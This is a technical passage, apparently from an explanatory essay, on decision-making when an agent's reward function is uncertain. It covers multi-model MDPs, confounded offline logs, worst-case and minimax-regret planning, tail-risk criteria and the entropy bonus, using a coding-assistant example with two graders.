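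Here the policy is the same in every model, but the occupancy measure is not, so the problem no longer reduces to an ordinary MDP. Steimle and colleagues show that it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Steimle's thesis, *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2019), credits Le Tallec with the first proof and gives a version based on a logic puzzle. The goal of the puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause might be "the first is true, or the second is false, or the third is true". In the corresponding multi-model MDP, each variable is a state with the actions "true" and "false", and each clause is a model in which the agent avoids a cost if its choices satisfy the clause. A policy that avoids the cost in every model solves the puzzle. Any one clause is easy to satisfy,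 but the problem is hard because the same choices must satisfy all of them.

The proof applies to policies that use only the current state. With several models, unlike in a single MDP, remembering the past can help. Steimle gives an example with two models that lead to the same state by different routes. The action that gives a reward of 1 in that state depends on the model. An agent that remembers its route always earns 1, while an agent without memory earns at most the larger of the two model weights. The agent never needs to see a reward, because the states it passes through are evidence about the model. Finding the best policy with memory is PSPACE-hard, and therefore also NP-hard.

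Steimle shows that a shortcut for planning backward from the end can fail. The shortcut chooses the action in each state with the highest weighted average value across the models, but the original weights may be wrong for the patients who reach that state. Suppose an improved patient in the example could have a minor operation, with a 60% cure rate for either illness, instead of the second dose. With the original weights, the second dose appears to have a 50% cure rate, so the shortcut would choose the operation. But the second dose is better, because only patients with illness X improve and it always cures them.

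Averaging the transitions can still be a reasonable approximation. In Steimle's case studies of machine maintenance and cardiovascular disease, the policy for the averaged model could perform quite well by several measures. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) later found that the loss from averaging tends to grow as the models differ more. The drug example is an extreme case because each dose either always works or never does.

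### Learning the average from someone else's records

An agent may have to estimate the mean reward from a log of past decisions. If the people or programs who made those decisions knew something about the label, the average reward for an action in the log can differ from what the agent would earn by taking that action. The log gives

$$\sum_z P(z\mid s,a)\,R_z(s,a)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_z w_z R_z(s,a).$$

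The difference arises because selecting the records with a particular action also changes the distribution of the hidden variable, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains. In statistics, a hidden variable that influences both the action and the outcome is called a confounder.

Suppose the coding log comes from programmers who usually knew which grader would judge their work. They specialized for the active grader 80% of the time, specialized for the other grader 10% of the time, and compromised the remaining 10%.

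| Action | Average reward in the log | Average reward without knowing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Specialize for A | 9.23 | 6 |
| Specialize for B | 8.42 | 4 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |

In the log, the compromise looks like the worst action, but it is the best one for an assistant that can't see the label. An assistant that always specialized for A because of this log would expect 9.23 but earn 6. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Training on the assistant's own attempts avoids the problem, because the assistant chose those actions without seeing the label.

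*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines. Gamblers choose a machine depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machine is blinking, and the payout rates depend on the same two factors. Gamblers who choose the first machine win 40% of the time, and those who choose the second win 15% of the time. When an experimenter assigns machines at random, gamblers win 35% of the time on the first and 37.5% on the second. Someone who relied on records of the gamblers' own choices would therefore pick the first machine, even though the second has the higher average win rate under random assignment.

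Even the experiment doesn't lead to the best policy, because it ignores the gambler's inclination, which is a clue to the hidden factors. The payout table implies that gamblers inclined toward the first machine would win 60% of the time on the second, and those inclined toward the second would win 30% of the time on the first. A gambler who always goes against inclination therefore wins 45% of the time on average, more than either machine pays under random assignment. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest expected reward given one's inclination, which is another case of conditional averaging. This method requires an agent whose inclinations respond to the hidden factors as the gamblers' do, and a program that has only the log may have no such inclinations.

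If the log includes the label, the agent can correct the averages even though it won't see the label when it acts. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study this situation. One of their examples is a clinical tool whose training records include socioeconomic information that it may not use once deployed. Their method weights each logged decision by the ratio

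$$\frac{\text{probability of the action under the new policy, given what it will see}}{\text{probability of the action under the old policy, given everything it saw}} .$$

To evaluate the policy of always specializing for A, records of that action get a weight of $1/0.8=1.25$ if A was active and $1/0.1=10$ if B was. The estimate is $0.6\times0.8\times1.25\times10+0.4\times0.1\times10\times0=6$, which is correct. If the denominator ignored the label, every record of that action would get a weight of $1/0.52$, and the estimate would again be the misleading 9.23.

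The correction needs some records of each action under each label. If the programmers had always specialized for the active grader, the log would contain no cryptic code judged by the reader, and no weighting could show how badly such code scores. In problems with many steps, the agent multiplies the ratios, so a few records can dominate the estimate. A hidden variable can also affect the next state, as in the problems that *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies, and the agent may then draw wrong conclusions from the log about the transitions as well as the rewards.

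Kim and colleagues also use the log to estimate how much the agent loses by not seeing the hidden variable. They learn one policy that uses the variable and one that doesn't, then compare the two on records not used for learning. In the coding example, knowing the label would be worth about 3 points. When the agent could observe several hidden variables at a cost, they recommend collecting those whose estimated benefit exceeds the cost.

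## Planning for the worst reward, for regret and for bad tails

Every calculation so far has relied on mixture weights. Sometimes people have no weights they trust, or they care more about avoiding a very bad outcome than about the average. They can instead list the reward functions they consider possible and choose the policy whose lowest expected return over the list is highest. The list is the uncertainty set $\mathcal R$, and the chosen policy, the worst-case policy, solves the max-min problem

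$$\max_\pi\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\langle R,d^\pi\rangle .$$

In the coding example, specializing for one grader earns 0 if the other is active, while compromising earns 7 under both. The worst-case policy is therefore to compromise, and we can find it without knowing how likely each grader is to be active. It guarantees an expected return of 7 under either grader, but bad luck within an episode can still lead to a lower total. As in the basic averaging result, the agent gets no evidence about the reward function until it has finished acting.

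### Solving the max-min problem

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, imagine a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides cameras in it. Each placement of the cameras gives a different cost, or negative reward, for being in each spot. The robot can't detect the cameras, so it can't change its route to avoid them. In another example, three judges evaluate a welding robot, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision, and any of them can eliminate it. The designer should then maximize the robot's lowest score, even though there is no opponent.

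If the uncertainty set is a finite list $R_1,\dots,R_M$, the max-min problem is a linear program, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The unknowns are the occupancy measure $d$ and the guaranteed return $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{d,\,t}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & t\le\langle R_i,d\rangle \quad\text{for every } i,\\ & \sum_a d(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,\\ & d\ge 0 .\end{aligned}$$

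Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P$ is the transition rule. The first constraint keeps $t$ at or below the return under every reward function. The second makes the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, which ensures that $d$ is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. Remembering past states and actions wouldn't improve the guarantee, because every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy without it.

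McMahan and colleagues found a faster method for large maps. Their algorithm keeps a short list of routes for the robot and a short list of camera placements for the opponent. It solves the small game between the two lists, which assigns a probability to each route and placement. It then adds the robot's best route against the opponent's current mixture of placements, and the opponent's best placement against the robot's current mixture of routes. It repeats these steps until neither list gains a new entry, at which point the solution of the small game also solves the full one. Finding the best route against a mixture is ordinary planning with a mean cost, so the algorithm solves a worst-case problem through a series of averaging problems. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, it took 30 rounds and about 18 seconds. The linear program took almost two and a half hours,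 partly because the solver ran low on memory.

### The least favorable mixture

Worst-case planning uses mixture weights implicitly. We can add every weighted average of the reward functions in the uncertainty set to that set without changing any policy's lowest return. This is because a policy's return under a weighted average of reward functions is the same weighted average of its returns under each of them, which can't be below the smallest of those returns. The enlarged set is convex, and each reward function in it is the mean reward for some mixture weights.

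For convex sets, Gadot and colleagues prove that the order of the two choices doesn't matter:

$$\max_\pi\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\langle R,d^\pi\rangle=\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\max_\pi\langle R,d^\pi\rangle .$$

On the left, an adversary picks the reward function after seeing the policy. On the right, the adversary picks first and the agent responds. The proof uses a minimax theorem from game theory, which applies because the return is linear in both the reward and the occupancy measure. The theorem also requires the set of reward functions to be closed and bounded, which is true of any finite list of reward functions together with their averages.

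Let $v$ be the common value of the two sides, $\pi^*$ the worst-case policy, and $R^*$ the adversary's choice on the right. Then

$$v\le\langle R^*,d^{\pi^*}\rangle\le\max_\pi\langle R^*,d^\pi\rangle=v .$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi^*$ earns at least $v$ under every reward function in the set. All the terms must therefore be equal, so $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for $R^*$. If the set came from a list of graders, $R^*$ is their mean reward under the least favorable mixture, the weighting under which the best policy earns least. An agent that guards against the worst case therefore also maximizes expected return under those weights.

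In the coding example, the best policy earns the least reward when grader A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, where compromising is optimal. Strictly between those weights, compromising is the only optimal policy, so optimizing for the mixture gives exactly the policy with the best worst-case reward.

Maximizing the worst-case reward often requires randomizing between actions. Suppose there are only two actions. The first earns 10 under reward function A and 0 under B, and the second earns 0 under A and 4 under B. Taking the first action with probability $x$ earns $10x$ under A and $4(1-x)$ under B. The worst-case reward is highest when these are equal, at $x=2/7$, which guarantees $20/7\approx2.86$. The least favorable mixture of A and B gives A a weight of $2/7$, and both actions then have a mean reward of $20/7$. An agent that knew only this mixture could take either action every time and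 expect the same average, but each action alone guarantees 0.

McMahan and colleagues warn of the same problem. Planning against the opponent's best mixture gives the robot a single route optimal for that mixture, but an opponent who anticipated the route could usually do more damage. In their solution for one map, the robot chooses at random among several routes, and the opponent's four most likely placements have probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11.

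Adding the averages to the set is harmless only if the agent can't see its rewards as it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions that the agent repeatedly chooses between. Under one reward function, the first action always gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The other reward function reverses them. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that can't see its rewards can guarantee an expected return of only 5, by choosing at random. An agent that can see them can try an action at random, learn which reward function is active, and take the better action from then on, for an expected return of $0.5+9=9.5$. But if the set also includes the average, under which both actions give 0.5, the agent may learn nothing from its rewards and the guarantee falls back to 5. So for an agent that sees its rewards, not knowing which of two graders is active is a different problem from not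 knowing how a single grader blends two criteria.

### Coupled and rectangular sets

Much of the research on robust planning uses a recursion instead of the linear program above. It works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

This equation takes the worst reward function separately in each state. That is correct if the set of reward functions is rectangular, meaning that the rewards in one state don't restrict the rewards in another. Such a set is called s-rectangular, or (s,a)-rectangular if the rewards for different actions in the same state are also independent. A list of graders is usually coupled across states, because if grader A is active in the first state, it is also active in the second.

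Suppose the coding assistant can accept or decline a job with two stages. Grader A gives 10 for the first stage and 0 for the second, and grader B does the reverse. Ignoring discounting, accepting earns 10 under either grader, while declining earns 4. But the recursion counts 0 for the first stage, because B might be active, and 0 for the second, because A might be. The job's computed value is therefore 0, so the assistant declines. This calculation assumes a reward function that gives 0 for both stages, which neither grader uses.

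Gadot and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On a coupled set, the recursion correctly solves a different problem, whose uncertainty set is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original one. The larger set can include combinations of rewards that the original set excludes, so the resulting policy may be too pessimistic.

The recursion can also miss a chance to hedge. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, takes one action and stops. The rewards depend on an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best action pays $1-t$. In the second, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays $2t-1$. An agent that always started in the second state should refuse the gamble, since it could lose 1. But the gamble pays most when the first state pays least. Taking it half the time gives an expected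 return of

$$\tfrac12(1-t)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2t-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $t$, whereas always refusing guarantees only 0. The right choice in the second state depends on how likely the agent was to start in the first. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some policy is optimal from every starting state.

The rectangular set can be much larger than the coupled one. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball with the smallest box around it. In 10 dimensions, the ball fills about 0.25% of the box. Most of a high-dimensional box's volume is near its corners, where many errors are near their maximum at the same time. The paper is about uncertain transitions, but the geometry is the same for rewards.

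Researchers assume rectangularity mainly to make computation possible. With uncertain transitions, worst-case planning over general convex sets is NP-hard, as Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The assumption is still common, for example in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). It is much less necessary when only the rewards are uncertain, because the linear program handles coupled lists of graders directly.

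### A penalty for concentrated behavior

Sometimes there is no list of graders, only one estimated reward function and a rough idea of how wrong it could be. Gadot and colleagues model this with a nominal reward $R_0$ and a limit $\alpha$ on the overall size of the error:

$$\mathcal R=\{R_0+E:\ \|E\|_p\le\alpha\},\qquad \|E\|_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}|E(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The set is coupled because a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The lowest return of a policy splits into two parts:

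$$\min_{\|E\|_p\le\alpha}\langle R_0+E,d^\pi\rangle=\langle R_0,d^\pi\rangle+\min_{\|E\|_p\le\alpha}\langle E,d^\pi\rangle=\langle R_0,d^\pi\rangle-\alpha\|d^\pi\|_q ,$$

where $1/p+1/q=1$. The last step uses Hölder's inequality, which says that $\langle E,d\rangle$ can't be below $-\|E\|_p\|d\|_q$, and some error of the allowed size reaches this bound. With $p=2$, the worst error is proportional to the occupancy measure, so the adversary reduces the reward most where the agent spends the most time. An agent can therefore protect itself by spreading out its visits. The penalty works somewhat like an entropy bonus, but it applies to the whole pattern of states and actions.

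Take a one-step problem with two actions whose nominal rewards are 6 and 5, with $\alpha=2$ and $p=2$. If the agent takes the first action with probability $x$, its guaranteed return is

$$6x+5(1-x)-2\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(2x-1)^2=1/7$, so $x\approx0.69$. The worst error lowers the first reward by about 1.82 and the second by about 0.82, which makes both actions worth about 4.18. Always taking the first action would guarantee only 4, because the adversary could apply the whole error budget to it. If the nominal rewards are correct, this protection lowers the average reward by about 0.31, from 6 to 5.69. If $\alpha\le1$, the agent should always take the first action.

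The best policy depends on the norm as well as on $\alpha$:

| Limit on the errors | Penalty | Probability of the first action | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors add up to at most 2 ($p=1$) | 2 × largest occupancy | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Root of the summed squares is at most 2 ($p=2$) | 2 × length of the occupancy vector | 0.69 | 4.18 |
| Each error is at most 2 ($p=\infty$) | 2 × total occupancy | 1.00 | 4.00 |

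With $p=\infty$, the set is a box and therefore (s,a)-rectangular. If episodes never end, every policy has the same total occupancy and so the same penalty. The policy that is best in the worst case is then also the best one for the nominal reward, and planning for the worst case only lowers the predicted return.

For an s-rectangular set with $p=2$ and the same radius $\alpha$ in every state, the penalty is $\alpha\sum_s\|d^\pi(s,\cdot)\|_2$. If an agent divides its time equally among 100 states and always takes the same action in a given state, this penalty is 10 times the coupled one, because the adversary can change the rewards in every state by the full radius $\alpha$.

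The recursion can't find the best policy for a coupled ball because changing the policy also changes the penalty. Gadot and colleagues instead estimate the occupancy measure, subtract the worst error from the rewards, and improve the policy with an ordinary gradient step. They prove that for $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the gap to the best guarantee after $k$ steps is at most a constant times $1/k$.

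They first tested the method on small random MDPs with 5, 10 or 15 states and 5 actions. They trained one policy with a coupled ball and another with an s-rectangular set, for many values of $\alpha$. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution centered on the nominal reward, with errors correlated across states and actions, and scored each policy by its average return over the worst 5% of draws. The coupled policy scored higher and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. But the test favors the coupled approach, because under normal errors the average of the worst 5% is the nominal return minus about 2.06 standard deviations. The subtracted term is a coupled penalty on the occupancy measure, though not exactly the one used in training.

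The second test used two simulated control tasks, one in which a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley and one in which a four-legged robot must walk forward. The first task added a penalty for small accelerations, and the second added one for staying near the center line. The range of accelerations or positions penalized was fixed in training but varied in testing. The robust method was compared with methods including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and domain randomization, which trained on randomly varied ranges instead. Each method had 10 runs per task. When the range was far from its training value, the robust method did best on both tasks, even though it had trained on only one range.

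It also beat PPO on the unchanged training reward. Gadot and colleagues cite earlier findings that this kind of regularization can improve average performance. If so, some of the advantage under changed rewards may come from better training in general, and the experiment doesn't separate this from robustness to errors in the reward.

### Minimax regret

Max-min looks only at how low the return can fall, even when no policy could have done much better. Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing the reward function:

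$$\text{regret}(\pi,R)=\max_{\pi'}\langle R,d^{\pi'}\rangle-\langle R,d^\pi\rangle .$$

A minimax regret policy minimizes the largest possible regret. Regan and Boutilier (2012) argue in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that this is a more intuitive standard for uncertain rewards, because it penalizes a policy under a given reward function only if another policy would have earned more under that function.

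In the earlier example, the first action pays 10 under A and the second pays 4 under B. If the agent takes the first action with probability $x$, its regret is $10(1-x)$ under A and $4x$ under B. These are equal at $x=5/7$. The table compares this policy with the max-min policy and with the policy that maximizes expected return when A has probability 0.6.

| Criterion | Probability of the first action | Return under A | Return under B | Average return | Largest regret |
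|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 5/7 | 7.14 | 1.14 | 4.74 | 2.86 |
| Max-min | 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 7.14 |

The minimax regret policy is also optimal for some mixture. With fixed weights, average regret is the expected return of an agent that knows the label, minus the agent's own expected return. The agent's policy affects only the second term, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing the mean reward. By the same minimax argument as before, the minimax regret policy is optimal for the weights that make knowing the label most valuable. In the original coding example, knowing the label was worth at most 3 points, which is also the largest regret of compromising. In the table's example, these weights are again $2/7$ for A and $5/7$ for B, so the two criteria have the same least favorable mixture and differ only in how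 they choose among tied policies.

Adding a constant to one grader's scores can also change the max-min policy, but not the minimax regret policy. Suppose the clarity reader (B) in the original coding example subtracts 10 from every score. B's scores are now never above those of the test suite (A), so a max-min agent always specializes for B. The minimax regret policy doesn't change, because the best score under B also falls by 10. Changing the scale of one grader's scores still affects both criteria.

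However, regret depends on options that the agent would never take. If the example in the table also had a third action with a return of −100 under A and 12 under B, the agent would never choose it, but the best possible return under B would rise from 4 to 12. The probability of the first action in the minimax regret policy would then fall from $5/7$ to $1/7$, while the max-min policy would stay the same.

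With only a few possible reward functions, finding the minimax regret policy isn't much harder than solving the max-min problem. One finds the best return $V_i^*$ under each reward function $R_i$ and then minimizes $\delta$ subject to $V_i^*-\langle R_i,d\rangle\le\delta$ for every $i$. Regan and Boutilier study a harder case, where each reward can lie anywhere in an interval. Finding the largest regret of even one policy then requires searching over reward functions and other policies together, and their exact method is practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

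They used regret to decide which questions to ask a person about an unknown reward function, such as whether the reward for an action is at least 5. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, their procedure found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then the intervals of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total length, so much of the reward function was still unknown. In a server-management problem with 900 state-action pairs, the questions covered only 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for a similar procedure using max-min.

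In the random problems, the minimax regret policies were also much closer to optimal under the true reward than the max-min policies. But the best regret-based procedure also asked more useful questions, and it usually outperformed the max-min procedures even on guaranteed return, the measure that max-min optimizes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using regret to choose questions than for using it to choose a policy when there is nobody to ask.

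### Percentiles and tail averages

If probabilities are available, an agent can use them and still be cautious. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria that trade off optimistic and pessimistic views. One form looks for the highest return $y$ that the agent can promise with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\langle R,d^\pi\rangle\ge y\big)\ge1-\epsilon .$$

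They find that some versions of the problem are efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. Normally distributed rewards show how simple it can be. If each reward has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the return of a policy is also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma\|d^\pi\|_2$. The agent can then promise, with 95% probability,

$$\langle R_0,d^\pi\rangle-1.645\,\sigma\|d^\pi\|_2 .$$

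This is the coupled-ball formula with $\alpha=1.645\,\sigma$, so $\alpha=2$ in the earlier example suits someone who wants a 95% guarantee and thinks the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2.

The formula also shows that it is too cautious to choose a ball large enough to contain the true reward function with 95% probability. With 50 uncertain rewards, the radius of that ball must be about $8.2\,\sigma$, five times as large as the percentile criterion requires. The larger ball provides a guarantee for every policy at once, but the agent needs one only for the policy it will use.

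A percentile criterion does not account for how bad the excluded cases are. Take the example where the first action gives a reward of 10 under A and the second gives 4 under B, and let A again have probability 0.6. An agent that wants a reward guaranteed with 60% probability should always take the first action, even if that action gave −1,000 under B. If it wants a 70% guarantee, it has to cover both A and B, and the max-min policy is best. Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach is neither fully Bayesian nor a bound on performance.

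A tail average takes the severity of bad cases into account by averaging over the worst fraction $\beta$ of the probability. Financial analysts call it conditional value at risk. For a list of graders with weights $w_z$, it equals

$$\min_q\sum_z q_z\langle R_z,d^\pi\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_z\le\frac{w_z}{\beta},\quad\sum_z q_z=1 .$$

The new weights $q$ are as large as the limits allow on the graders under which the policy does worst. Maximizing a tail average is therefore another max-min problem, in which the adversary can raise each weight by a factor of at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ the weights can't change, and the agent maximizes the ordinary mean reward. When $\beta$ is no larger than the smallest original weight, the adversary can choose any mixture, so the agent follows the max-min policy for the whole list.

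In the same example, averaging over the worst 80% lets the adversary lower A's weight from 0.6 to 0.5, and always taking the first action is still best. Once $\beta$ falls below 0.56, A's weight can drop to $2/7$ and the max-min policy becomes best. The switch is abrupt because there are only two graders.

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) apply tail averages to rewards inferred from demonstrations. They maximize a weighted sum of the expected return and the tail average over the plausible reward functions, so a user can set the balance between performance and safety. For a finite sample of reward functions, this is again a linear program. In the two-action example with $\beta=0.4$, the agent switches from the max-min policy to always taking the first action when the expected return has more than about 48% of the weight.

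### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Max-min is often criticized because one unlikely reward function can determine the policy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the coding assistant faces a third grader besides A and B. This grader gives 1 for refusing the task and 0 for any code, while A and B give 0 for a refusal. The max-min policy now refuses with probability $7/8$ and compromises otherwise, which earns 0.875 under every grader. Always compromising would earn 6.93 on average. The least favorable mixture gives the third grader a weight of $7/8$, so the assistant acts as though that grader were 87.5% likely instead of 1%.

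Calculating these implied weights is a useful check on any worst-case policy. If nobody would defend the weights as beliefs, the policy needs another justification. This could be a real opponent who chooses the reward function after studying the policy, as in the camera problem, or a requirement to satisfy every judge, as with the welding robot. Under that requirement, the probability that a particular judge is active is irrelevant because all of them will score the work.

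Without a reason of this kind, the usual remedy is to limit what the adversary can do. A coupled set rules out many implausible combinations of rewards, and rough probabilities can limit the adversary further. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level. For the coding assistant, one could be at least 99% confident that the grader is A or B and certain that it is one of the three. Under the worst probabilities that fit these statements, always compromising is still the best policy and earns 6.93 on average. This method doesn't require knowing how likely A is compared with B. Maximizing the average over the worst 5% of cases also leads to always compromising, but it requires a probability for each grader.

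Minimax regret gives the same answer without any probabilities, since compromising loses at most 3 points under A or B and only 1 under the third grader. But minimax regret can be more cautious than max-min. If the third grader gave 100 for a refusal instead of 1, the minimax regret policy would refuse about 91% of the time and the max-min policy only about 7%. Max-min protects most against graders that give low rewards whatever the agent does, while minimax regret protects most against graders under which the wrong choice loses a lot. Neither accounts for how likely those graders are.

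## When acting at random is the best answer

An agent that gets no clue about which reward function is active and maximizes expected return never needs to act at random. A popular family of training methods makes agents act at random anyway, by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) investigated which problems these methods solve and found two. In both, the agent doesn't know its reward function.

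### The entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy in a given state measures how unpredictable its action is:

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and $\log n$ if it chooses equally among $n$ actions. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, also known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, maximizes the expected return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy at every step, where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. In a one-step problem, the best policy is

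$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{b}e^{r(b)/\alpha}} .$$

Suppose a slot machine has two arms that pay 2 and 1. An ordinary agent always pulls the first arm. With $\alpha=1$, the entropy-regularized agent pulls it with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)\approx0.73$. With $\alpha=10$ the probability is 0.52, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it is almost 1.

Researchers usually defend the bonus in one of three ways, and Eysenbach and Levine find problems with each. The bonus may help the agent explore, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also train a random policy. Many researchers remove the randomness before they evaluate the trained agent, which suggests that a random policy was not their goal. A second defense is that the method follows from probabilistic inference, but following that derivation exactly would produce a risk-seeking agent. Finally, the bonus may make the optimization problem smoother,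 but this doesn't explain why solving the smoother problem should give a good solution to the original one.

### Trying until something works

Their first answer concerns an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds. Exactly one option works, and it stays the same throughout. The agent believes that option $i$ is the right one with probability $p_i$, and it must use the same probabilities $\pi_i$ at every attempt. If option $i$ is the right one, the agent needs $1/\pi_i$ attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts is

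$$\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The expected number of attempts is not linear in the policy, so the agent can't minimize it by maximizing the mean reward. Shifting a little probability to option $i$ saves attempts at the rate $p_i/\pi_i^2$. At the optimum this rate is the same for every option, since otherwise the agent could save attempts by shifting probability from an option with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, and the lowest expected number of attempts is $\big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\big)^2$.

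With two options that have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1:

| Way of choosing | Probability of trying the likelier option | Chance of success on the first attempt | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier option | 1 | 0.80 | infinite |
| Probability matching | 0.8 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Equal chances | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2 |

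Always choosing the more likely option is best for a single attempt, but 20% of the time the agent would never succeed. With the square-root rule, the agent gives up some early successes to avoid very long searches.

The rule predates its use in reinforcement learning. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, derived it for a searcher who samples points at random and must get very close to the target to find it. If the target's location follows a bell curve, the best sampling distribution is a bell curve about 1.4 times as wide. *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) calls the rule the square-root principle and gives a version for a finite number of places, also assuming that the sampling probabilities can't change during the search.

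Entropy-regularized learning gives the square-root rule if $\alpha=1$ and the reward for option $i$ is $\tfrac12\log p_i$, because exponentiating that reward gives $\sqrt{p_i}$. Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to tasks with many steps, where success means following one particular sequence of states and actions. They prove that a suitable reward function exists if some policy can produce the sequences in the right proportions, but acknowledge that the proof gives no method for finding it. If success depends only on where the agent ends up, the reward is simpler: half the log of the target probability, given at the last step.

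They tested the one-step result on 10 random problems with five arms. In each problem, they drew the probabilities $p_i$ at random and gave the agent noisy observations of $\tfrac12\log p_i$ for the arms it pulled. The agent estimated these rewards and chose arms in proportion to the exponentials of its estimates. Its expected number of attempts converged to the minimum. This confirms that the agent can learn the policy from noisy rewards. But they had already built the square root into those rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether an entropy bonus reduces the number of attempts with a reward function a designer would ordinarily write.

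### Do animals follow the rule?

Eysenbach and Levine also hoped to help explain probability matching. In the usual experiment, one option yields a reward more often than another, and a subject who matches picks each option about as often as it yields a reward. They use the term more broadly, for choosing options in proportion to their utility or exponentiated reward, and cite reports of such behavior in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. In one comparison of Yale students and rats, the students nearly always matched, while the rats almost always chose the better option. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that evolution favored creatures that handled uncertainty well and avoided adversaries.

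The square-root rule gives little support to matching in the usual sense, where $\pi_i=p_i$. Matching makes every term in the sum equal 1, so the expected number of attempts always equals the number of options, the same as when choosing uniformly at random. An animal adapted to this kind of search would pick the likelier option less often than a matching animal does. The rule could help explain why animals vary their choices, but not how often they choose each option.

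### An agent that remembers its failures

An agent with a memory should try the likelier option first and switch if it fails. With probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it needs

$$0.8\times1+0.2\times2=1.2$$

attempts on average, compared with 1.8 for the square-root rule, and it never acts at random. With 10 equally likely options, remembering failures lowers the average from 10 attempts to 5.5. The square-root rule is therefore the best answer only for a fixed policy without memory.

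Eysenbach and Levine call this assumption strong, but consider it realistic where a failure provides no information about the true task. That defense doesn't fit their own problem, because each task there has one solution and stays the same until the agent solves it, so every failure rules out the solution the agent tried. The physician in their example prescribes a different medicine when the first one fails, but a policy without memory might prescribe the same one again.

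The assumption fits better when the agent can't learn from its failures. Suppose a program sends the same prompt to a language model until an answer passes a test, and each answer is independent of the earlier ones. If one approach works for 80% of such problems and another works for the rest, and the prompt doesn't reveal which is needed, the model should use the first approach two thirds of the time. Training for the average reward of a single answer would push the model toward always using the first approach, and the program would never solve the other 20%. If the program added each failed answer to the prompt, the model could switch approaches after a failure, and the average number of calls could fall to 1.2.

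### The entropy bonus as a worst case

The second answer concerns worst-case planning. Take any probabilities $q(a)$ over the actions. The average of $-\log q(a)$ under the policy is never below the policy's entropy, and it equals the entropy when $q=\pi$. With $\alpha=1$, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r(a)]+\mathcal H(\pi)=\min_q\ \mathbb E_\pi\big[r(a)-\log q(a)\big].$$

The right side describes a game in which the agent picks $\pi$ and then an adversary picks $q$, which changes the reward from $r(a)$ to $r(a)-\log q(a)$. Since $\log q(a)$ is never positive, the adversary can only add to the reward. It wants to add as little as possible to the actions the agent takes often, but its probabilities must sum to 1, so adding little to one action means adding a lot to the others.

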